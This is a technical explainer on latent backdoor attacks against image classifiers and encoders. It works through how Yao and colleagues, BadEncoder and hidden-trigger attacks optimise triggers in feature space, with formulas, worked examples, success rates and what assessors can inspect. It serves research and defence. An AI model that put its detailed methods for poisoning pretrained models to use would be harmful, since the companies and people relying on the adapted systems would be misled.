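# Backdoor triggers optimised in feature space for classes a model does not yet have

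## How a model can carry a backdoor for a class it has no label for

A latent backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a pretrained neural network and that takes effect only after someone else adapts the network to a new task. Like any backdoor, it depends on a trigger, a pattern such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph, which makes the compromised model give the attacker's chosen output whatever else the input contains. In a latent backdoor, that output is a class for which the published model has no label. For example, a model that recognises celebrities may carry a backdoor for a particular office worker, which has no effect until the worker's employer adapts the model to recognise its staff. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises.

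### Layers, features and transfer learning

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_0$ is the image itself, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and biases that the training process adjusts, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The numbers $a_i$ are the layer's activations, and the activations that an input produces at an internal layer are its features there. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to more complex shapes. The last layer, the classification layer, turns the final features into one probability per label, and the label with the highest probability is the model's answer. Labels exist only in this last layer. Everything before it works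 on features.

Few organisations can afford to train such a network from scratch. VGG-Face, the face-recognition model that Yao and colleagues attacked, was trained on 2.6 million photographs of about 2,600 people. A company that wants to recognise a few dozen employees therefore downloads a model of this kind, called the teacher model, and adapts it. This is known as transfer learning. If the teacher has $N$ layers, the company copies the first $N-1$, adds a new classification layer for its own labels, and trains the resulting student model on its own photographs. Often it freezes the first $K$ layers, leaving their weights unchanged, and trains only the remaining $N-K$. Freezing reduces the data and computing needed, because the early layers already produce useful features. The publisher of a teacher usually recommends a value of $K$. Google and Facebook tutorials of the time suggested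 training only the last layer.

Many pretrained models have no classification layer, so they have no label for any class. These encoders take an image and output a feature vector, and developers can train them on unlabelled images. As Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) describe in *BadEncoder*, users typically run a modest set of labelled images through the encoder and train a classifier on the resulting vectors. OpenAI's CLIP is a well-known example, with an image encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

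Freezing the encoder is still current practice. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large general-purpose image encoder and obtains strong results while mostly keeping it frozen in its evaluations. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark on dental images, compares a frozen encoder with two alternatives, updating every weight and using LoRA, which trains small extra matrices inside the layers and leaves the original weights fixed. Those matrices can still change the features, so calling an encoder adapted with LoRA "frozen" could be misleading.

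### Why relabelling is not enough

An ordinary backdoor is trained into a model through mislabelled examples. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of a training set, stamped a pattern on the copies, gave them the target label, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough. For each of the 90 pairs of true and target digits, the network failed to give the target label on at most 0.09% of stamped images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On American traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it on a stop sign near the researchers' office also worked. Such a model passes ordinary accuracy tests because a user's validation images don't contain the trigger.

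Gu and colleagues then tried to carry a backdoor through transfer learning. They took the backdoored American traffic-sign network, which had three classes, kept its convolutional layers (the early layers that extract features), and retrained the later layers from scratch for five classes of Swedish sign. The resulting network was right on 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of images stamped with the trigger. A Swedish network built from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Part of the backdoor had survived, since neurons in the last convolutional layer that had fired only for the trigger in the American network still did so in the Swedish one. But the trigger now caused mistakes without leading to any Swedish sign of the attacker's choosing.

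The celebrity model has no label for the office worker, so the attacker cannot relabel a stamped photograph as that person. Adding a label temporarily is not enough by itself, because the company will throw away the classification layer, which contains the link from trigger to label. The attacker could instead wait and tamper with the student model, but that requires access to the company's system during the short period between adaptation and deployment.

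### Tying the trigger to features

Yao and colleagues attach the trigger to the features of the target class and leave the victim to supply the label. Suppose the attacker has some photographs of the employee. The celebrity model has no label for the employee, but the photographs still produce characteristic features at each internal layer. The attacker picks one of those layers, the matching layer $K_t$, then searches for a suitable trigger and changes the teacher's weights so that any photograph bearing the trigger produces nearly the same features there as the employee's own photographs do. During this work, the attacker gives the model a temporary classification layer that includes the employee. The attacker restores the original layer before release, so the published model lists only celebrities.

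The company now adapts the model by freezing the first $K$ layers, with $K \ge K_t$, and training the rest on clean photographs of its staff. The resulting student is $g(F(x))$, where $F$ is the first $K_t$ layers and $g$ is everything after them. Training teaches $g$ to map the employee's features to the employee's name, a link the attacker could not supply. A stranger wearing the trigger produces almost the same features, so $g$ gives almost the same output. How the company trains $g$ hardly matters, provided that $g$ learns to recognise the employee well enough.

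Yao and colleagues state this as a lemma, which holds "with a high probability" if the user freezes at least the first $K_t$ layers and includes the target class. Their proof is informal at one point. Very similar features do not guarantee identical answers, as identical features would, because later layers can in principle separate two nearby points. But the company's data do not train the layers to do this, because they contain no photographs with the trigger. Experiments are needed to find how close the features have to be.

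### What the attacker controls

A provider who trains and releases the model could plant such a backdoor, and so could a third party who downloads a clean model, alters it and republishes it. Jia and colleagues point out both possibilities for encoders. The attacker needs the computing power to retrain the teacher, some images of the target, and a larger collection of similar images of other people or things. The target images can be few; Yao and colleagues used 45 photographs in their main face experiment and also tested the attack with one. The attacker has no access to the student's training data and takes no part in the student's training.

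The attack depends on somebody eventually building a student model that includes the target, so the attacker has to do some guessing and may have to plan well ahead. The conference slides for *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* give the example of a university department that intends to install face recognition the following year, and a doctoral student who wants the supervisor's access in order to approve a thesis. An attacker who is unsure of the eventual target can plant backdoors for several candidates. Yao and colleagues did this for several politicians in one teacher model, supposing that one of them would later become president. The attack stayed close to fully effective for up to three targets and still worked about 60% of the time with nine.

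The attacker must also guess which layers the user will freeze, which is easier because the attacker writes the release instructions. A user who ignores them and retrains from an early enough layer removes the original version of the backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) later built an attack that can survive training of the whole network. Their attacker, like the earlier one, cannot tamper with the victim's data or training procedure, but must anticipate the kind of task and collect a small dataset resembling it. For a pneumonia detector, that might be a small set of public chest X-rays. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

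The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists latent backdoors under backdoor poisoning, which makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger. It treats model poisoning, which directly modifies a trained model to add malicious functionality, as a separate category. These categories fit latent backdoors imperfectly, since the description of model poisoning is at least as useful to someone judging a downloaded model because it directs attention to the weights.

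A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change that an attacker computes for one input to fool a model nobody has tampered with. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, note that universal adversarial patches are more like backdoor triggers, since one patch can fool a clean model on many inputs. These patches usually succeed less often than a planted trigger, especially when the attacker wants a specific output. The resemblance still makes defence harder, because finding a pattern that misleads a model does not prove that somebody put it there.

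### Measuring whether the attack works

The trigger can appear in a poisoned training example or in a triggered input. A poisoned training example has a label (a false one, in Gu and colleagues' attack) and affects the model by changing its weights. A triggered input is given to the finished model and sets off behaviour the model already has, without changing it. An attacker who plants a latent backdoor trains the teacher privately on images with the trigger, so the company never receives those images. The company first encounters the trigger in a triggered input, such as an image of a visitor at the door wearing a printed sticker.

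Two measures describe the student. In the form that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give them, clean accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on ordinary test inputs, and attack success rate is the probability that the model assigns a triggered input to the target class:

$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t]$$

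Here $f$ is the student, $y$ the true label of input $x$, $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ the target class. An attacker wants both numbers to be high.

The face experiment by Yao and colleagues is the closest to the running case. The student learned to recognise 65 people whom the teacher did not know, including the target. The trigger was a square covering 4% of the image. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, or 92.4% on average when the attacker had only one photograph of the target. The student's clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a student built from the clean teacher. Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. That is fair for their other three tasks, where the student from the altered teacher did slightly better than the one from the clean teacher, but the 5.6-point loss for faces is not trivial. However, a company that has only the altered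 teacher has no clean student to compare with, and may well be content with 91.8%.

Attack success rate can mislead, because it may count inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter flip rate. It leaves out inputs whose true class is the target, and counts a success only where the model gave some other answer without the trigger and the target class with it:

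$$\text{ASR}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\#\{y \neq t,\ f(x) \neq t,\ f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{y \neq t\}}$$

The two measures can give very different results. In one of their tests, the model sorts medical images into "tumor" and "no tumor", the attack's target is "no tumor", and the victim retrains the whole network. The original latent attack scores 57.0% by the usual measure and 1.9% by the flip rate. Nearly all its apparent success came from images that were tumour-free or that the model already classified as tumour-free without the trigger. Yao and colleagues' face result is much less susceptible to this problem, since their test photographs showed people outside the student's task and the student had 65 possible answers.

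### What an assessor can inspect

Organisations that take models from outside can often see little or none of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, explains that the programme therefore concentrated on examining models for backdoors after training. The report describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model, and trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that would act as a trigger. Gao and colleagues also distinguish offline inspection, before a model goes into use, from online inspection, while it runs. Either kind can examine the data or the model. The evidence available for a latent backdoor depends heavily on the stage at which the model is inspected.

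| Stage | What the assessor may have | What is there to find |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, before adaptation | Weights, list of labels (none for an encoder), release instructions | Altered weights, but no label for the target |
| Student's training data | The user's own images and labels | Nothing, since the attacker never touched them |
| Student, after adaptation | Weights, the new labels, clean test images | A working backdoor whose target now has a label |
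| Inputs in use | Each input, its features and the model's answer | The trigger, on the occasions when the attacker uses it |

A clean result on the student's data is therefore no evidence about the teacher. An assessor also cannot find the target by testing the teacher's labels one by one, because the teacher has no label for it. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, works by testing each label in turn. It needs the target's label, so Yao and colleagues could run it only on the student, where it returned a pattern quite unlike the real trigger.

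A defender's access matters as much as timing. Abbasi and colleagues classify defenders by whether they can inspect a model's internals or only query it, and by whether they can see the training data or have only the model. The company in the running example has the weights of both teacher and student, and can record the features of every face at the door. A business that rents face recognition from that company sends in photographs and gets back names, so it can examine the photographs but not their features.

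## Finding a trigger whose features match the target class

An ordinary backdoor can use an arbitrary pattern, because retraining on false labels teaches the network to associate the pattern with the target class. The yellow square in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack, for example, was unrelated to speed limits. The trigger for a latent backdoor, however, has to move the features of any image towards those of one particular class. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the pattern before they write the backdoor into the weights.

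### Preparing the images and the teacher

The attacker first gathers two sets of clean images. The target set, $X_t$, shows the target class, such as the office worker from the earlier example. The non-target set, $X_{\setminus t}$, shows other things of the same general kind, such as other people's faces. For their face experiment, Yao and colleagues took the 45 photographs of the target from PubFig, a collection of pictures of public figures. The non-target set was about 3,000 photographs of 31 people from the teacher's training data. They left out the other 2,600 or so people to reduce computation.

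An attacker may not need inside knowledge to get images of the target class. Li (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, a dissertation by one of the attack's inventors, points out that LinkedIn profiles and public staff directories contain photographs of employees. Anyone can also predict that a system for American roads will have to recognise stop signs. The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will call the class, because the trigger is optimised to match the class's features rather than its label. For example, a backdoor for Elon Musk works whether the student model labels him "Musk" or "Tesla Founder".

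Next, the attacker replaces the teacher's classification layer with the temporary one, which covers both sets, and retrains the network on both. Retraining matters most when the teacher's task is far from the student's. In the iris experiment, the teacher was the face-recognition network, but the student identified people by their irises alone. A network trained only on whole faces may produce much the same features for every iris, in which case a trigger that matched the target's iris features would match everyone else's too. Yao and colleagues retrained the network on about 8,000 iris images of 480 other people, plus three images of the target. The retrained weights, called $\theta$ below, stay fixed throughout the search.

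### The search

The attacker decides where the trigger goes before working out what it looks like. The mask $m$ is a matrix the same size as the image $x$, with 1s where the trigger goes and 0s elsewhere. In all of Yao and colleagues' experiments, the mask marks a square at the bottom right covering 4% of the image. They chose this shape so that the trigger would not occur naturally in an input.

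A second matrix of the same size, $\Delta$, holds the trigger's pattern and colour intensities. The stamped image, which the formula for attack success rate wrote as $T(x)$, is then

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \circ x + m \circ \Delta$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Where $m$ is 0, the original pixel remains. Where $m$ is 1, the pixel from $\Delta$ replaces it. The trigger therefore hides whatever was underneath, as a sticker would, and the entries of $\Delta$ outside the mask have no effect.

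With the mask settled, the attacker looks for the pattern

$$\Delta^{opt} = \underset{\Delta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{x \in X_{\setminus t} \cup X_t} \ \sum_{z \in X_t} D\big(F(x'),\ F(z)\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the stamped image $A(x, m, \Delta)$, and $F$ gives an image's features at the matching layer $K_t$ of the network with weights $\theta$. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of features are. Yao and colleagues use the mean squared error, which averages the squared difference over all the features, though other measures are possible. The outer sum runs over the images that receive the stamp, and the inner sum runs over the clean images of the target. The argmin is the $\Delta$ that makes the total smallest.

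The paper's text describes stamping only non-target images, but its formula also includes stamped images of the target. The difference can hardly matter for faces, because the target contributes only 45 of more than 3,000 images.

Gradient descent is the usual way to solve this kind of problem. The attacker calculates how the total would change if each pixel under the mask became slightly brighter or darker, shifts each one in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Ordinary training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes only the pixels.

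The double sum looks expensive, since the face experiment has well over 100,000 pairs of images. With squared error, however, it simplifies. Let $n$ be the number of stamped images and $\bar{F}$ the average of their features, and let $n_t$ be the number of target images and $\mu$ the average of theirs. Apart from a constant factor, the total equals

$$n_t \Big[\, n \,\lVert \bar{F} - \mu \rVert^2 + \sum_{x} \lVert F(x') - \bar{F} \rVert^2 \Big] + n \sum_{z} \lVert F(z) - \mu \rVert^2$$

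where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The last term depends only on the target's own photographs, so no choice of pattern can change it. The pattern can affect the two terms in the square brackets. One is an offset, the distance between the average stamped image and the average target image. The other is a spread, which measures how much the stamped images still differ among themselves. A perfect trigger would bring both to zero, and every stamped image would then have exactly the target's average features.

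### An example with three pixels

A network small enough to work by hand shows why the search usually falls short of this. Suppose an image has three pixels and the matching layer produces two features, given by $Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger covers only the third pixel, so the mask is $(0, 0, 1)$ and the only number to optimise is that pixel's value, $d$. For simplicity, the stamped set contains only the two non-target images, $(1, 0, \cdot)$ and $(0, 1, \cdot)$, where the dot marks the pixel that the trigger will replace. The target's features are $(3, 2)$.

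After stamping, the first image has features $(1 + 2d,\ d)$ and the second has $(2d,\ 1 + d)$. Adding up the squared distances from $(3, 2)$ gives

$$(2d - 2)^2 + (d - 2)^2 + (2d - 3)^2 + (d - 1)^2 = 10d^2 - 26d + 18$$

The slope of this curve is $20d - 26$. It is negative at $d = 0$, so the search brightens the pixel until the slope reaches zero at $d = 1.3$.

| Trigger pixel $d$ | Features of the first image | Features of the second image | Offset | Spread | Total |
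|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 17.00 | 1.00 | 18.00 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.3 | (3.6, 1.3) | (2.6, 2.3) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The search reduces the distance from 18 to 1.10, or only to 2 if pixel values cannot exceed 1, as in many image formats. Of the 1.10, 0.10 is offset, because changing $d$ moves both images' features along one fixed direction, two steps in the first feature for each step in the second, and the target doesn't lie exactly on the line that their average follows. A trigger with a second pixel might move the average onto the target.

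The other 1.00 is spread, and no value of $d$ reduces it. The two images differ in their first two pixels, which the trigger doesn't cover, and $W$ passes that difference straight through to the features. Adding trigger pixels outside the first two would not help, because in a network of this kind a trigger adds the same amount to the features of every image. Removing the spread requires changing $W$, which the weight update after the search does.

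Whether a remaining distance of 1.10 harms the attack depends on what else the student has to recognise. Suppose the company also employs someone whose features are $(3.6, 1.3)$. A student that picks the closest match would classify the first stamped image as that colleague and the second as the target.

Real networks are more flexible. VGG-Face applies the non-linear ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, a feature might equal $\max(0, x_1 - 2d)$, where $x_1$ is a pixel outside the trigger with a value between 0 and 1. Once $d$ reaches 0.5, this feature is zero for every image, so the trigger has removed its spread.

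A real trigger also has many more numbers to adjust. VGG-Face takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a square covering 4% of the image contains about 6,000 values, compared with 4,096 features at the layer that Yao and colleagues matched for faces. But the same 6,000 values have to work for every face that might carry the trigger. The search reduces the gap as far as it can, but the objective doesn't guarantee that the gap will close.

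### Whether the optimisation matters

Yao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could skip the search, use an arbitrary pattern and leave all of the matching to the weight update. They tried 100 randomly generated patterns on traffic signs. Each gave an attack success rate below 20%, and the student's clean accuracy became unpredictable. The optimised trigger reached 100% attack success with 85.6% clean accuracy, slightly above the 84.7% of a student from the clean teacher. Yao and colleagues found consistent results on the other three tasks but show only those for traffic signs.

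Li also tried plain white, yellow and blue triggers, which succeeded less than 5.5% of the time. They had essentially no effect, since the student in this experiment chooses among 17 kinds of sign and would hit the target about 5.9% of the time by picking at random. The plain yellow square worked far better in the ordinary backdoor, probably because Gu and colleagues' retraining only had to produce one label, whereas the update here has to bring a whole list of features close to the target's.

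All of these success rates come from finished students, after the weight update and the victim's own training, so they compare two starting points for the full attack and don't measure how well the search works alone. Yao and colleagues argue that the optimised trigger starts the weight update closer to its goal and makes it more likely to converge. This seems plausible given the three-pixel example, where the search removed most of the distance before $W$ changed. It leaves open whether an attacker with much more computing power could make a random pattern work.

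The result gives assessors a reason to look for more than plain stickers. In this version of the attack, the trigger is a computed pattern that depends on the target, the matching layer and the retrained teacher. An attacker who wants backdoors for several people has to compute a trigger for each.

### How many images the attacker needs

The attack needs few images of the target. Yao and colleagues used at most 50, and for irises they used three. They then repeated each experiment with a single target image, averaging the results over 20 runs per task, or 16 for irises.

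In those experiments the attacker's images came from the same collection as the victim's training data, which makes the attack easier. The researchers also tested the attack with images from other sources. For stop signs, they photographed signs on an American street with smartphones. For irises, they cropped the eyes out of headshots found through Google, while the student was trained on photographs that eight volunteers took of their own eyes. For politicians, they used low-resolution headshots from Google to attack a student trained on frames from high-resolution YouTube videos.

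| Task | Where the target images came from | Target images | Success rate | Success rate with one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same collection as the student's data | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| Traffic signs | Same collection | 50 | 100% | 70.1% |
| Faces | Same collection | 45 | 100% | 92.4% |
| Irises | Same collection | 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Stop signs | Smartphone photographs | 10 or 16 (the paper gives both) | 100% | 67.1% |
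| Irises | Headshots found online | 5 | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Politicians | Headshots found online | 10 | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The change of source did little to weaken the attack. Yao and colleagues reported the same success rates when they published the attack at a conference in November 2019, six months after the preprint.

Using only one image weakened the attack much more, perhaps because the search aims at the average of the target's features. With a single photograph, that average reflects the photograph's particular lighting, angle and expression, so it may differ somewhat from the features of the class that the student will learn. The attack weakened most for digits. Yao and colleagues believe this is because the digit network is small, with four layers against sixteen for faces, and so leaves less room to adjust the features. They may be right, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and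 the experiments don't isolate the effect of network size.

The non-target set can also be small. For faces, photographs of eight people were enough for 100% success, and photographs of two people gave 83.6%. For irises, 32 of the 480 available people were enough. When Yao and colleagues varied the number of photographs per person in the face experiment, four gave 100% and two gave 93.1%. If that test kept all 31 people, four each comes to 124 photographs. These requirements are for the trigger search and the weight update combined, and Yao and colleagues credit the benefit of extra classes to the update.

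In the tests with outside photographs, the target is more realistic than the trigger. The stamping formula puts the pattern on the same pixels every time, in exactly the intended colours. A sticker on a visitor's cheek would shift, tilt and catch the light. Yao and colleagues discuss stickers on road signs as a threat, but they don't describe any test using photographs of a printed trigger. Their success rates are therefore better evidence about an attacker who can edit the image file than about one who has to stand in front of the camera.

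### How the trigger differs from a universal perturbation

The search resembles the optimisation of universal adversarial perturbations, such as patches that can fool a clean model on many inputs. Both methods optimise one pattern over a collection of inputs while the weights stay fixed. The maker of a universal perturbation typically cannot alter the victim's network, so the pattern alone has to cause the misclassification. Someone planting a latent backdoor can also alter the teacher, so the pattern can move an input's features only part of the way towards those of the target class.

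There is no backdoor yet when the search ends, because the search doesn't alter the weights. It only produces $\Delta^{opt}$, which the attacker keeps. At this stage the pattern is a kind of universal perturbation that targets features rather than a label. It might already fool a student built from a clean teacher some of the time. Yao and colleagues report no success rate for that case, so it is unclear how much of the 100% success rate the pattern could achieve without tampering.

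An assessor who has recovered a suspicious pattern can test whether it exploits something specific to the suspect teacher if they have a clean copy of the same teacher and the student's training data. The assessor builds one student from each teacher in the same way and stamps the pattern on the same test images. If the pattern succeeds about equally often on both students, it exploits a weakness that the clean network shares. If it succeeds far more often on the student from the suspect teacher, the difference must come from that teacher's weights.

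## Which measure of similarity to optimise

Yao and colleagues use mean squared error to measure how closely features match. Later attacks use other measures, and several match triggered inputs to something other than the target's features. The choice affects which images the attacker has to collect and what an assessor might notice.

### Squared error and the target's average

The split into offset and spread relies on a property of squared error: comparing a stamped image with every photograph of the target gives the same answer as comparing it with their average features, $\mu$. To see why, take one stamped image $x'$ and one target photograph $z$, and split the difference between their features into two steps that pass through $\mu$:

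$$F(x') - F(z) = \big(F(x') - \mu\big) + \big(\mu - F(z)\big)$$

Squaring this and adding up over the $n_t$ target photographs gives

$$\sum_{z} \lVert F(x') - F(z) \rVert^2 = n_t \lVert F(x') - \mu \rVert^2 + 2\big(F(x') - \mu\big) \cdot \sum_{z} \big(\mu - F(z)\big) + \sum_{z} \lVert F(z) - \mu \rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero because differences from an average sum to zero. That leaves the squared distance to $\mu$ and a last term that is constant during the search.

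Suppose the target has two photographs, with features $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 2)$, so that $\mu = (3, 2)$. A stamped image with features $(3.6, 1.3)$ has squared distances of 3.05 and 0.65 from the photographs, 3.70 in total. Its squared distance from $\mu$ is 0.85. Doubling that and adding the constant 2 also gives 3.70.

The average may not resemble any real photograph. If the office worker wears glasses in half of the pictures, $\mu$ lies somewhere between the two groups. This does not hurt the attacker if the student has only a linear classification layer after the matching layer. The features that such a layer assigns to one class form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. A layer that recognises all of the target's photographs therefore also assigns their average to the target. If there are more layers in between, this is not guaranteed.

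Squared error also gives the most weight to features with large values. A feature that ranges up to 100 can outweigh one that ranges up to 1, even if the student relies on the smaller one.

When the match is close, triggered inputs cluster tightly around $\mu$ at the matching layer, while real photographs of the target are more spread out. An assessor with several suspicious inputs might find that their features are more alike than those of photographs of one person usually are.

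The last term is constant only while the weights stay fixed. When an attacker changes the weights, the target's features change too, so optimising over all pairs would also bring the features of the target's photographs closer together.

### Cosine similarity

BadEncoder, the attack on encoders by Jia and colleagues, uses cosine similarity:

$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

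Cosine similarity equals 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. It can rank candidates differently from squared error. If the target's features are $(3, 2)$, then $(6, 4)$ has a cosine similarity of 1 but a squared error of 13, while $(3.6, 1.3)$ has a slightly lower cosine similarity of 0.97 but a squared error of only 0.85.

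When every feature vector has length 1, minimising squared distance is the same as maximising cosine similarity, because the squared distance is then $2 - 2s(u, v)$. The averaging result also holds in a similar form for cosine similarity. Maximising the sum of a stamped image's similarities to several target images is the same as maximising its similarity to the average of their directions.

Whether the length of a feature vector matters depends on what the user builds on the features. CLIP can classify an image without training examples by comparing the image's features with those of a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and picking the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. Length has no effect on this choice. A classifier trained on the raw features may respond to length, so it may classify two images differently even if their features have a cosine similarity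 of 1.

### The three losses in BadEncoder

BadEncoder starts from a clean encoder $F_0$ and gradually changes its weights to produce an altered encoder $F$. The attacker needs at least one image of the target class, which Jia and colleagues call a reference input, and a "shadow dataset" of unlabelled images. For one target class, with $r$ target images in $X_t$ and a shadow dataset $S$, the three losses are

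$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{r\,|S|} \sum_{z \in X_t} \sum_{x \in S} s\big(F(x'), F(z)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{r} \sum_{z \in X_t} s\big(F(z), F_0(z)\big), \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} s\big(F(x), F_0(x)\big)$$

The attacker minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms. Jia and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default.

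$L_0$ is the matching objective, which moves the features of triggered images towards those of the target. $L_1$ keeps the target's features close to those the clean encoder produces. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, so that classifiers built on the altered encoder stay accurate.

Jia and colleagues removed one loss at a time to test whether the attack needs all three. Their encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The user's task was to classify images from STL-10, a similar collection with ten classes, and the target class was "truck".

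| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.14% | 10.38% |
| Altered with all three losses | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Altered without $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Altered without $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Altered without $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without $L_0$, the trigger does no better than on the clean encoder. Removing $L_2$ also makes the trigger less successful, which is more surprising because that loss is there to protect accuracy. Jia and colleagues explain that the classifier becomes so inaccurate that it no longer recognises the reference truck. Triggered images may still resemble that truck without being labelled "truck".

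The partial failure without $L_1$ probably has a related cause. Both things that $L_0$ compares can move, so the optimisation can satisfy it by moving the reference truck towards the triggered images. The reference may then end up away from the other truck photographs that the user's classifier learns from.

In a further test, the attack's success depended heavily on the reference image. With one photograph of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time. With two others, used separately, it succeeded 11.64% and 0.23% of the time, because the finished classifier misclassified both. Using all three together gave 99.24%. An attacker who cannot see the user's classifier can therefore use several images in case some are misclassified, though this test covers only one set of three.

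The shadow dataset is easier to obtain. Jia and colleagues tried 10,000 photographs of food, which have little to do with any of the user's tasks. The attack still succeeded 98.15% of the time on STL-10, 93.27% on German traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers.

The method also worked on two encoders that companies had released. Success rates were between 98.93% and 99.99% on a Google encoder trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and at least 99.33% on CLIP, including when CLIP classified images from sentences alone. However, the 100% success rate on house numbers when CLIP had no training examples means little, because the classifier was too inaccurate to be useful (11.73%) and the clean encoder already gave the target digit for 53.55% of triggered images.

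### A fixed trigger and a moving encoder

In BadEncoder, the attacker picks a simple trigger in advance, usually a white square in the bottom right corner, and changes only the encoder. Jia and colleagues note that the attacker could also use the same losses to optimise the trigger, but they leave this for future work because the plain square already works.

Experiments differ on whether an attacker can skip the search for a trigger. In Yao and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time. With BadEncoder, a random pattern reached 100% on STL-10, slightly above the white square. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One difference is that the square covered about 10% of each image in Jia and colleagues' main BadEncoder tests, compared with 4% in Yao and colleagues' attack. Smaller squares sometimes worked as well. With the CIFAR-10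 encoder, a square 3 pixels wide was enough for house numbers, but traffic signs needed 10 pixels. With an encoder trained on STL-10, 3 pixels were also enough for traffic signs. For an assessor, this means a plain sticker can be the trigger of a feature-space backdoor.

Jia and colleagues also compared BadEncoder with the latent backdoor attack. They built a teacher classifier on top of the encoder and ran the original attack's public code on it. They gave both attacks the same single image of the target. They also gave the latent attack 10% or 50% of the test images from the other classes, with labels, and measured success on the remaining test images.

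| Task | Latent attack, 10% of other images | Latent attack, 50% of other images | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 7.14% | 12.63% | 98.73–98.81% |
| House numbers | 0.19% | 24.16% | 99.09–99.15% |
| STL-10 | 9.63% | 12.77% | 99.39–99.59% |

Using a single target image weakens the latent attack, but it can't explain the whole gap. In Yao and colleagues' tests with one image, average success ranged from 46.6% to 92.4%. The original attack seems to work poorly on encoders trained without labels, at least in Jia and colleagues' version.

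The comparison doesn't show that cosine similarity is a better measure than squared error, because the attacks also differ in their triggers, their other losses and how they use the encoder. A fair test would change only the measure.

### Feature collision in the training data

The attacks described so far move triggered inputs towards the target class in feature space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) instead alters training images of the target class so that their features match those of triggered images from another class. This is called a feature collision because two images that look different have nearly the same features.

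Suppose the attacker wants a company's system to mistake one employee for another when the first wears a sticker. The attacker takes a photograph $z$ of the second employee and a photograph of the first with the sticker added, $x'$. Then the attacker looks for a poisoned image $p$ that solves

$$\min_{p} \lVert F(p) - F(x') \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - z \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

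The constraint limits how much any pixel of $p$ may differ from the corresponding pixel of $z$. In most of the experiments, the limit was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The poisoned image still looks like the second employee, so that person's name is the correct label, and the trigger does not appear in the image. When the company trains its classifier, the classifier learns to associate that name with features of the first employee wearing the sticker.

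One such image would work only for one photograph and one position of the sticker. To cover more cases, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisoned images together. At each step they stamp a new random batch of source photographs at random positions and pair each poisoned image with a stamped photograph that has similar features. They then reduce the distance within each pair and undo any pixel changes beyond the limit.

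The company's training moves the boundary between the two classes, without the attacker changing any weights. The attack requires that the class already exist when the attacker acts, and that the attacker can get poisoned images into the training data, for example by leaving them on the web. It is therefore not a latent backdoor. It leaves evidence in the student's data, but inspecting that data may not reveal the attack, since the labels are correct and no trigger is visible.

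In one result, a trigger covering less than 2% of the image reduced accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%. That classifier had only two classes, so every mistake counted as a success for the attacker. The attacker had poisoned about 12.5% of the target's training images.

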